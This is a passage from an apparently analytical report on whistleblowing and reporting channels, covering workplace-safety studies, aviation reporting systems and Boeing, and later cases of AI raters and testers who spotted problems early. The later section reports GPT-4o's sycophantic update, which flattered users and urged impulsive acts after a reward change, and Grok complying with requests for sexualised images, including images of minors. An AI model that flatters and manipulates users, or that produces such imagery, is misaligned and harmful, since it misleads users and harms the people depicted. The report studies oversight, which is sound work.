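*Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2022) used regression discontinuity to account for differences between workplaces. This method compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it, and here the cut-off was half the votes in a union election. A workplace where the union received 52% of the vote is probably much like one where it received 48%, but only the first gets a union.

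One study linked union elections at 31,052 private workplaces between 1985 and 2009 to the records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. A narrow union win led to about seven extra inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. All of the increase came from inspections that followed complaints, and none from those OSHA scheduled centrally, as we would expect if unions led to more inspections by helping workers complain.

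A union win also made a union representative roughly 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspector, which hardly ever happened without a union. Ayres and Braithwaite used this arrangement as their simplest example of tripartism. Where unions won, inspectors cited about two more violations a year per 100 workplaces. So the study is relevant to the power to report and, because of the accompanied visits, to the power to investigate.

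The share of inspections that found at least one violation stayed about the same, so the additional complaints don't seem to have brought many false alarms, though raters' reports of faults in a model still might do so.

Sojourner and Yang found no fall in injuries. Their injury data were poor, covering only about a quarter to a third of workplace deaths, and unionizing may increase the share of injuries that get recorded. A given workplace also got only about one extra inspection every 140 years. But Sojourner and Yang cite another study of union elections that used better accident data and also found no effect. The evidence that unions increased enforcement is therefore much better than the evidence that this made workers safer.

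The main rival explanation is that luck didn't decide all the close elections. The number of elections changes abruptly at the 50% line, probably because employers and unions dispute individual ballots when the count is close. Sojourner and Yang found that the two groups of workplaces had similar records before the vote, and their results held when they left out the closest elections. Oddly, enforcement increased only where the union won with 55% of the vote or less. Sojourner and Yang suggest that unions with stronger support can solve problems without calling an inspector.

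### Laws against firing workers who report

By default, a US employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason. Federal safety law gives workers the right to complain to OSHA, but an employer that retaliates faces no fine. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

State courts began to fill this gap in the 1970s by letting workers sue employers that fired them for claiming injury compensation and, later, for whistleblowing. Workers could win punitive damages, which go beyond their actual losses to punish the employer. By 1990, 42 states had adopted the legal rule behind these suits, up from 15 in 1980.

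*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compares the change in injuries in states that adopted this protection with the change over the same period in states that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. The 2022 working version measures serious accidents by counting the inspections that OSHA must make when a worker dies or at least three are hospitalized. These inspections fell by 11–13% relative to employment. A separate count of workplace deaths gave almost the same result.

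Many state legislatures also passed laws against retaliation. Those protecting injury claims had no measurable effect, and those protecting whistleblowers had a smaller and less certain effect than the court rule. These laws usually carried lower penalties than the court rule, and the ones that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more. The power to report seems to need penalties for retaliation that are large enough for an employer to notice.

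Johnson and colleagues found that injuries had not already been falling faster in the adopting states, and that deaths outside work did not change, which makes it less likely that those states were getting safer for other reasons. The timing of adoption also depended partly on when a suitable case reached a court. But a different court rule, which required employers to act in good faith when dismissing anyone, was associated with an even larger fall in accidents before the researchers allowed for each state's own trend. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from greater job security, or from other changes in states whose courts favoured workers.

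Workplaces with unions benefited most, with about 20% fewer serious accidents. The estimated fall in non-union workplaces was smaller and could have been due to chance, and it almost disappeared in the most detailed analysis. Unions probably helped because they told workers about the rule and supported those who used it. The rule doesn't apply to many people on short-term or contract work, so a similar protection for AI workers would do little for freelance raters unless it explicitly included them.

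Workers may fear a lawsuit as well as dismissal. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues studied state laws that protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. They compared the same company's sites in different states, so differences between companies can't explain the result. Injuries fell more at sites in states that adopted such laws, especially strong ones. This is relevant to raters who fear that a vendor will sue them, although these laws don't automatically cancel an NDA.

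### Hotline reports, lawsuits and settlements

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 listed US companies made through internal hotlines. The data came from a vendor that sells these systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The reports went to the companies themselves, so the study is about a weaker power than reporting to someone independent.

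The two researchers compared companies by how actively staff used the hotline, which they measured partly by the number of reports. They gave the main results of an earlier draft in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Each one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with the following differences.

| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
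|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total paid in settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Companies with more hotline reports did not face more lawsuits, as would be expected if reports simply reflected how much misconduct a company had. This fits the idea that managers learn about problems early enough to fix them. Heavier hotline use was also not associated with more whistleblowing to regulators, so there was no sign that active hotlines encouraged staff to take complaints outside the company.

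But good management could explain both the reports and the lower legal costs. The companies with active hotlines tended to be more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed. A well-run company may encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Stubben and Welch had no natural experiment, such as a close election or a new court rule, to separate these explanations, so their study provides the weakest evidence of cause and effect among the four main studies.

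Lawsuits and settlements also measure what misconduct costs a company, not how much harm it does. An AI company's legal costs might fall if it used raters' reports to prepare its legal defence, even if it didn't fix the model. Soltes found hotlines with broken links and disconnected phone lines, so an active hotline at one company doesn't show that hotlines work elsewhere.

### Why counting complaints is misleading

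The number of true reports is the number of problems multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose that supervisors threaten 100 raters in one year, and 10% of them report it. The next year, supervisors threaten 50 raters, but 40% report it because they have a new independent channel. Reports double from 10 to 20 even though threats have halved.

Sexual harassment claims rose sharply in 2017 as the #MeToo movement grew, and Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, ask whether harassment had suddenly increased or people had become more willing to speak up about it. In an article carried by the hotline vendor NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch say that many leadership teams described zero reports as a goal. A company can easily achieve this by not telling its employees about the hotline.

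Complaints can also fall while conditions get worse, which would mislead a regulator that looked only at complaints. Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied a programme that made local US agencies share arrested people's fingerprints with immigration authorities. They compared local industries with different shares of Hispanic workers as the programme spread between 2008 and 2013. Where all the workers were Hispanic, complaints to OSHA fell by at least 18% relative to places with no Hispanic workers, but serious injuries rose by at least 16%. Complaints per serious injury therefore fell by about 29% (0.82 / 1.16 ≈ 0.71).

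Neither effect appeared where a union represented the workers, perhaps because unions can help workers complain anonymously. Grittner and Johnson also describe a 2005 raid in North Carolina in which immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting and arrested those without papers. Complaints then dropped at North Carolina workplaces that had many Hispanic workers. Data workers could likewise stop trusting a reporting channel if a vendor used it to identify critics.

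An overseer needs at least one measure that depends less on workers' willingness to report.

| Measure | Why it is more reliable | Possible version for data work |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and severe injuries | Employers can hardly hide them | Serious faults that become public after a model's release |
| Violations found in scheduled inspections | Complaints don't decide where inspectors go | Faults found when outsiders test a random sample of answers |
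| Records kept for another purpose | Nobody has to complain to create them | Vendors' logs of working time, pay and closed accounts |
| Faults that researchers plant | Researchers know how many there are | Share of planted faults that raters report |

These measures have weaknesses too. Severe events are rare; for example, the union mines in Morantz's study had only 75 deaths in 18 years. Vendors control their logs and could alter them. The share of complaints that investigators confirm is an unreliable alternative, because it can be highest when workers are so frightened that they report only what they can prove.

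### Agreement and conflict with the randomised trials

Morantz found a split between recorded and serious injuries, which strengthens Boudreau's tentative finding in Bangladesh that recorded injuries rose while clinic visits fell. Johnson and colleagues' results on penalties fit those of the Gujarat trial, where the plants most at risk of closure cut their pollution most.

The studies conflict on whether more enforcement makes workplaces safer. Safety improved within months in Bangladesh, but Sojourner and Yang found no fall in injuries after unions won elections. The amount of enforcement could explain the difference, since buyers monitored the Bangladeshi factories closely, while a typical US workplace gained very few inspections.

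The studies also differ on how much workers contributed. Workers apparently added little to the improvements in Gujarat and Bangladesh, whereas complaints prompted all the extra inspections in the US election study. An AI regulator could therefore improve company-led audits without involving raters, but it would still need raters' complaints to learn about problems its scheduled tests don't cover.

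## Reporting programmes that employers captured or let lapse

A regulator that relies on complaints needs workers to keep sending them for years and someone to keep acting on them. Employers have sometimes controlled a reporting programme from the start, ignored its results or let it lapse during a dispute. Aviation is a useful comparison because it has had one successful, long-lasting programme, several that broke down and one that failed to prevent a famous accident.

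### A channel that the regulator pays for but does not run

In October 1974 an incident at United Airlines foreshadowed the crash of a TWA flight that December, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. The programme had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. In April 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System began instead, funded by the FAA and run by the space agency NASA.

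NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker tells NASA about a mistake or a hazard.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days. One of them may phone the reporter for more details.
3. NASA sends the reporter's name and address back as proof of filing and deletes its own copy.
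4. NASA warns whoever can fix the problem, without naming the reporter, and puts selected reports in a public database. It destroys the originals.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided they reported it within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

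NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. After more than 1.4 million reports, it said it had never revealed a reporter's identity. FAA funding evidently did not deter workers from reporting, so who reads the reports seems to matter more than who pays. But we can't credit NASA's involvement alone, because an FAA official also insisted on strong immunity when the agencies designed the system.

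Some of these reports reveal problems that an audit checking only for compliance would miss. In 2023 NASA relayed a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but could be hard to identify in bad weather, and it promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

Workers can report problems through the system, but NASA can't make anyone fix them. NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. Airports and airlines usually have their own reason to respond, since they don't want crashes. An AI company might have less reason to act on an alert that its chatbot flatters users, especially if users enjoy it.

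*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns against basing statistics on ASRS reports alone. Pilots have the most to gain from reporting mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway.

A similar system for data workers would have an advantage over an anonymous hotline, because an analyst could question the rater before deleting the rater's name. Immunity would also help, since a rater who has approved a dangerous answer by mistake has a good reason to hide it if the vendor removes inaccurate raters from projects.

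### Airline programmes that lapsed over discipline

Many US airlines also have their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. American Airlines started the first in 1994, and by the end of 2008 more than 70 companies had nearly 170 of them, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). In most of these programmes, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report and decides how to correct the problem. This gives workers some power to investigate as well as to report. The airline is not supposed to discipline anyone because of a report, unless the report points to a possible crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification.

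Pilots' reporting programmes lapsed at four airlines: Delta in 2006, and American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. In each case, the airline and the union disagreed about whether the airline treated pilots fairly when they filed reports. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the company of disciplining captains for inadvertent errors and wanted stronger job protection. These disputes ended the programmes because each programme expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it.

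The employers may not have been entirely to blame. American's programme ended during contract negotiations, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a non-profit, criticised both the airline and the union for allowing this. The union may have used the programme to gain leverage, but it also had a direct reason to leave if reports were putting pilots' jobs at risk. Of the cases here, this comes closest to workers' representatives capturing a programme for their own ends, but the public statements don't show that they did.

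The programmes came back fairly quickly once the parties agreed on terms. Delta had gone more than two years without reports from its programme when it announced a revised version in January 2009, modelled on the one at Northwest, which it had just merged with. American restored its programme that March, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called it the last big one to return.

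William Voss, the foundation's president, wanted to abolish the renewal rule because it made the programmes too fragile. Rory Kay of the Air Line Pilots Association wanted to keep some form of renewal, arguing that the programmes depend on trust, which new people have to earn. A scheme for data workers could meet both concerns by reviewing its terms every two years while keeping the old protections in force until the parties agree on new ones.

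Courts can threaten such a programme even when the employer keeps its promises. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. A federal judge later upheld an order for Comair to release reports from its programme, because Congress had never passed a law to keep them confidential. A court could likewise override a vendor's promise of confidentiality to raters.

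### Boeing's Speak Up channel

After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing launched Speak Up, an internal website for reporting safety concerns confidentially. Congress also ordered a review by an expert panel, which conducted more than 250 interviews. The panel's findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

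The panel found that employees doubted whether Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. Managers did not consistently enter these concerns in the company's safety system, so Boeing could lose track of them. Managers who controlled pay and discipline might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company. Boeing did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports.

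The panel also examined more than 1,000 Boeing employees who inspect and approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They can refuse to approve a plane, a power that no hotline provides, but Boeing pays them. A reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Some of these employees said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both these employees and the FAA's own oversight team.

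The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who had delegated authority, to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the colleague had decided that it did not meet the standards. In January 2026 Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and hundreds of other violations (Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*). Senator Richard Blumenthal called the sum a cost of doing business.

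In-house red teamers are in a similar position to these employees, except that red teamers usually can't block a release. Giving them that power would not make them independent if the managers responsible for the launch still decided their pay and promotion.

On 5 January 2024, a piece of fuselage covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off* (Burg, 2025) reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal accident investigation board, said problems had already appeared in internal audits and employees' Speak Up reports. So fear was only part of the trouble at Boeing. Some workers had used Speak Up, but the company had not corrected the underlying problems.

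Boeing has since stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager and now lets reporters track their reports online, according to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). The number of reports rose by 220% in 2024, and Boeing says that by 2025 it had nearly quadrupled from the 2023 level.

Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* notes that Boeing did not give the actual number of reports, and suggests that the blowout caused part of the increase. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* put the rise in the first two months of 2024 at more than 500%. If reports in 2023 came in at a steady rate, these figures imply that reporting during the rest of 2024 was still about two and a half times the 2023 rate, so the increase seems to have lasted beyond the immediate alarm over the blowout.

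An outside firm has also surveyed the employees who do delegated work. The share who felt that someone had interfered with them in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024. The fall is encouraging, but the 2024 figure still represents more than 50 people. A third of those surveyed that year did not answer, and employees who feared retaliation may have been less likely to respond.

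The FAA seems satisfied with Boeing's production quality. In July 2026 it said it would let Boeing issue safety certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. But Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the transport department's inspector general is now examining how well the FAA supervises aircraft makers.

A recent lawsuit also alleges that Boeing's human resources department forwarded a senior pilot's confidential complaint to the manager it named, and that Boeing fired the pilot weeks later (Romero (2026), in *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*). The claim is unproven and concerns human resources, not Speak Up, but employees who believe it may not care which department was responsible.

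Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said in November 2026 that employees will keep coming forward if they feel heard, respected and protected (Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026)). The expert panel had recommended a firmer measure, extending a joint reporting programme with the FAA to every Boeing site. Joint programmes let outsiders see reports that a company might prefer to ignore. When the panel made its recommendation, Boeing had such an agreement only in Washington state, with the machinists' union.

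### Committees that employers created

US employers set up their own bodies to represent workers long before hotlines existed. The movement began in 1915 with a plan at the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company and eventually covered two million or more employees, according to Kaufman (2000). Many employers hoped that workers who had a company committee would not want an independent union. Employers tried to "beat the unions at their own game", according to a textbook quoted in a court opinion reproduced by vLex.

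In 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, which guaranteed workers the right to bargain through representatives of their own choosing, as the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* explains. The act also banned employer-dominated labour organisations.

The Supreme Court read this ban broadly in its 1959 Cabot Carbon decision, which Justia and law.co summarise. The company had created employee committees that handled grievances and made proposals about matters such as seniority, holidays and sick leave. An appeals court thought the law did not cover the committees because they did not bargain in the traditional way, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

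Historians long dismissed company unions as shams. Kaufman (2016), in *Experience with Company Unions and their Treatment under the Wagner Act*, explains that research since the 1980s has been more positive. He adds that critics of the Wagner Act's ban on such unions worry that it stifles genuine participation. The machinists' union (IAM) replies in *Employer Dominated Labor Organizations* that the law already allows many forms of employee involvement.

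Even a company committee that settles everyday grievances well may be a poor place to report something managers want to hide, because managers can change the committee's rules or close it. The Bangladeshi safety committees worked better when foreign buyers put pressure on the factories, but the old American plans usually had no outsider to put pressure on employers.

A US AI company that created a committee of employees to discuss pay and workloads could break the law, but a committee that discussed only faults in models probably would not, because the ban concerns working conditions. The act also excludes independent contractors, so a platform could set up a docile committee of freelance raters without violating the ban.

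### Surveys and apps run for brands

Clothing and electronics brands now collect complaints through "worker voice" tools. LeBaron and colleagues discuss Laborlink, a mobile survey and grievance tool owned by the auditing company Elevate, and a worker survey from the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group. They argue that these tools add workers' answers to the existing audit system without giving workers a protected, collective way to demand changes. They also see the tools as one of the extra services auditors offer to keep clients.

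The operators defend the tools on grounds that do not depend on giving workers power over their employer. Elevate argued that ordinary audits cannot detect harassment, so companies need to ask workers directly. The Responsible Business Alliance said its survey would help improve grievance systems, workers' education and training for managers.

Both sides may be right about different things. The Bangladeshi survey experiment supports the operators on detection, but it also suggests that brands can get falsely reassuring answers when they ask workers directly. LeBaron and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that brands will act on bad results, but they don't measure how often brands fail to act.

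An AI company could make a survey of its vendors' raters more credible by committing to remedies before it saw the answers. For example, it could promise an independent check of pay records if more than 5% of raters reported unpaid work. This would make it harder for the company to dismiss an inconvenient result.

### Conditions for reliability and capture

The table compares how the five kinds of channel usually work.

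| Channel | Who funds it | Who reads reports first | Protection from discipline | Who investigates | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | FAA | NASA | Limited immunity from FAA penalties, and no names in NASA's warnings | NASA analysts, to a limited extent | A warning that nobody has to act on |
| Airlines' joint programmes | Mainly the airline | Usually a committee of airline, union and FAA | Strong on paper, but it can lapse | The committee | An agreed correction |
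| Boeing's Speak Up | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's own promise | Boeing, but no longer the direct manager | Boeing decides |
| Employer-created committees | Employer | Committee or managers | Little that is independent of the employer | Employer | Employer decides |
| Brands' surveys and apps | Brand, supplier or industry group | Survey operator | No binding protection | Brand or its auditor | Brand decides |

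These cases suggest four conditions:

- **Someone who can't punish the worker reads the report first.** The FAA's first programme failed this test. For a rater, both the vendor and the AI company may be able to cut off work, so neither should learn the rater's name.
- **The protection survives a quarrel.** A scheme is easy to capture if the employer can threaten to end it whenever the results are unwelcome. Unions can use the same threat, which is another reason for protections that continue by default.
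- **Reporters find out what happened.** Without an answer, a worker can't distinguish a false alarm from a warning that somebody ignored, and has little reason to report again.
- **An outsider can see which serious reports remain unresolved.** More reports would not have prevented the Boeing blowout if nobody had acted on them. The outsider also needs some protection from capture, given the agreements between Boeing and FAA managers.

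None of the five fully meets all four conditions. The Fair Food Program comes closer, although its council also depends on buyers and donors.

Like the factory disasters, these famous cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often employers capture reporting programmes. The four pilots' programmes that lapsed were only about 2% of the airline programmes that existed at the end of 2008, and they made the news because the airlines were large and the disputes were public. Other programmes may have ended without publicity, or continued officially while receiving hardly any reports. NASA's system is unusual too, because people study it for its success.

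A better study would list every reporting programme that companies in one industry started in a given period and follow them all. Soltes's hotline test came closer by choosing companies at random, but it could not show whether a company later used reports against its staff.

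## What annotators and testers found in AI systems before the public did

Nobody has kept a full record of the warnings that data workers and testers have given about AI systems. We know of only a handful of cases, most of them because somebody talked to a journalist. In each of the six below, a person who tested, rated or labelled an AI system raised a concern before most of the public knew about it.

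| Case | Who noticed something | What they noticed | Where the concern went |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI's own expert testers | Behaviour that "felt" slightly off | Colleagues deciding on the launch |
| Grok, 2025 | Data workers at xAI and safety staff at X | Sexual requests, some involving children | Company flags and managers, then journalists |
| Meta's smart glasses, 2026 | Labellers at the vendor Sama | Intimate footage of people who seemed unaware of the camera | Two Swedish newspapers |
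| Siri, 2019 | Apple's contractors | Private conversations recorded by accident | Technical fault reports, then a newspaper |
| Google's chatbots, 2023 | Raters working for vendors | Too little time to check answers | Congress and journalists |
| LaMDA, 2022 | A Google engineer | What he took for signs of sentience | Google executives, then a newspaper |

### The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o

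On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had looked useful when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

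The update generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and launched the update.

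By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, three days after completing the release. It later said that the launch was the wrong decision and that the testers had been noticing a problem its measurements missed.

This is the best-documented of the six cases, because OpenAI admits that its testers had noticed something its metrics didn't show. But the testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for good behaviour thoroughly, could try every new model, and could reach the people in charge of the launch. A freelance rater has none of those advantages, so the case is better evidence for listening to in-house red teamers than for giving monitoring power to data workers.

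The warning was also vague. A manager who hears that a model feels slightly off doesn't know what to test. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Ordinary users were no better at spotting the fault at first, since their thumbs-up ratings had probably helped cause it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. The second promise gives testers' reports more weight, but OpenAI still decides how to act on them, and no outsider can check whether it has overruled its testers again.

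### xAI's data workers and the misuse of Grok

The warnings about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were more specific and came months before the worst misuse. xAI employs hundreds of data workers, whom it calls AI tutors, to label Grok's output. In September, Business Insider (2025) reported that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Pathak's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, its reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom described sexually explicit material, in some cases including requests for abuse imagery. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* reports that some staff said Grok had complied with such requests.

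We can't infer from these interviews that a third of xAI's data workers saw such material, because people with disturbing experiences may have been more willing to talk.

xAI had told its workers to flag harmful material, but it is unclear what happened to the flags. US companies must report child abuse imagery they find to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre said that xAI had filed no reports for 2024, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported AI-generated material, according to Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*.

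That changed in 2025, when xAI filed more than 135,000 reports, according to a letter from the company's Fernández (2026) to the US senator Charles Grassley. Late in the year, the centre told xAI that its reports lacked details that police needed, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. Fernández did not break the year's reports down by month or explain how xAI had found the material, so the workers' flags may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

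In December 2025, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes how users then had Grok put real women into sexual poses and revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

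Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal. His statement doesn't directly contradict the estimate, because the group counted sexualised images, which need not show nudity. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 (Common Sense Media, *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images*, 2026), and British and European regulators opened their own. X promised to block such edits of real people wherever they are illegal, but the misuse was still going on in April, according to an NBC News investigation cited by the campaign group NCOSE (2026).

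How well the workers foretold all this depends on which warning we count:

- **The accounts published in September** certainly came first. They showed that Grok had weak limits on sexual content, but they mostly concerned explicit requests and abuse material, whereas the later scandal was mainly about altered photographs of real women.
- **One worker on the image generator** told the Post of frequent requests to "undress" people from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is almost exactly what happened in public later. But the Post published the account after the scandal, and hindsight may have made the memory sharper.
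- **Safety staff at X** repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. This was the closest to a real forecast. The Post learned of it from two people, and investigators could check the dates because some of the warnings were in written messages.

None of these people is known to have predicted the December merger, which greatly increased the number of people who could misuse the tools. The fault was already public by then. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok's edits of women's photographs had received more than 27 million views. But only insiders knew how often Grok complied and how few people were working to stop it.

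For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members. Staff at X had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with concerns. X's main check for child abuse imagery compared pictures with a database of known illegal ones, so it could not recognise an image that Grok had just created. In this case, the lack of anyone able and willing to act on workers' reports was a bigger problem than the workers' power to make them.

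xAI's data workers were also not simply observers of the fault. The company had at first told several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, it had told at least one worker that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine. So some of the people best placed to raise the alarm were being paid to train Grok on sexual material.

### What labellers saw through Meta's glasses

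Sama workers in Nairobi who labelled images and video from Meta's smart glasses found that the people in the footage often didn't seem to know that anyone would see it. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published the workers' accounts on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. They had spoken to more than 30 Sama employees, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports.

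The workers said they had seen footage of bank cards and of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One reasoned that the wearers could not have known, or they would not have been recording (PetaPixel, *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage*, 2026).

UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains that the footage came from questions to the glasses' built-in AI assistant, not from the photographs and videos that people deliberately take. The assistant captures an image, or sometimes a video clip, to answer these questions, and contractors then rate a portion of the answers. Since late 2024, the assistant has automatically determined whether a question requires the camera, so if it mistakes a remark for a command, it may photograph whatever the wearer is looking at.

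Meta's own filter is supposed to blur faces and number plates before anyone reviews the images, but the workers said it sometimes failed. Meta doesn't deny that people review some of the data, and told Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, that many other companies do the same. The dispute is about whether customers were properly told and whether the filter works. Published accounts also conflict on consent. UploadVR reports that users can't opt out of the review, while The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* describes it as applying to people who opt in.

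The workers had little hope of raising the matter internally. One told the newspapers, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." The Next Web reports that they had no way to flag footage they thought the glasses had captured without consent, and that Sama's contracts typically included NDAs. Talking to journalists was therefore a risk, but it brought quick results:

- In early March, Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta for information. Kenya's regulator also announced an investigation.
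- The same month, US customers sued Meta over its claim that the glasses were designed for privacy. On 31 August they widened the case to include bystanders whom the glasses had recorded. Nothing has yet been proven in court.
- Less than two months after the newspapers published, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of them on the cancelled programme, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).
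- On 9 November, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that Sama was closing down and selling its assets.

Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, but did not name the standards or say when it had assessed Sama. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out and that the standards it meant were standards of secrecy. Meta has not responded to that allegation.

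The timing fits Wambalo's explanation, and Meta's refusal to give details makes Meta's explanation harder to believe. But a company might also drop a vendor because of a scandal without meaning to punish anyone, or because it was already unhappy with the work. Knowing when Meta first considered ending the contract would help settle the question, as would knowing how it treated other vendors whose work was no better but whose staff had kept quiet.

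The liquidation is even harder to connect to the glasses. Sama blamed lawsuits, and it was already in court over an older contract to moderate content for Facebook. In one such case, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. Losing Meta's business can't have helped, but we don't know whether Sama would have survived with it.

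Whatever Meta's motive, other data workers could easily conclude that speaking out endangers their colleagues' jobs as well as their own, since more than 30 people talked to the newspapers and over a thousand lost their jobs. A law forbidding employers to dismiss whistleblowers might not have helped, because Sama employed the workers but Meta decided to end the work.

### Siri's contractors in 2019

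Apple had faced nearly the same complaint seven years earlier. In July 2019, The Guardian reported that contractors who graded Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Many of these recordings were made by accident, when Siri mistook another sound for its wake-up phrase. Apple replied that reviewers heard fewer than 1% of daily requests and that the recordings were not linked to users' Apple accounts.

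The contractor who spoke to The Guardian said that staff were encouraged to report accidental recordings, but only as a technical problem, and that there was no procedure for sensitive content. Apple therefore had a channel for reporting faults that made Siri less accurate, but not for reporting harm to the people it recorded. A channel for data workers needs categories for both, or reports of harm will be filed as technical faults.

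The press report worked much faster than that channel had. Apple suspended the grading within about a week, apologised in August and made human review opt-in. It also said that only its own employees would listen to recordings. That was better for customers' privacy, but hundreds of contractors in Ireland lost their work. Even if retaliation played no part, those losses could discourage other contractors from reporting privacy problems, because they can see that a report may end the project.

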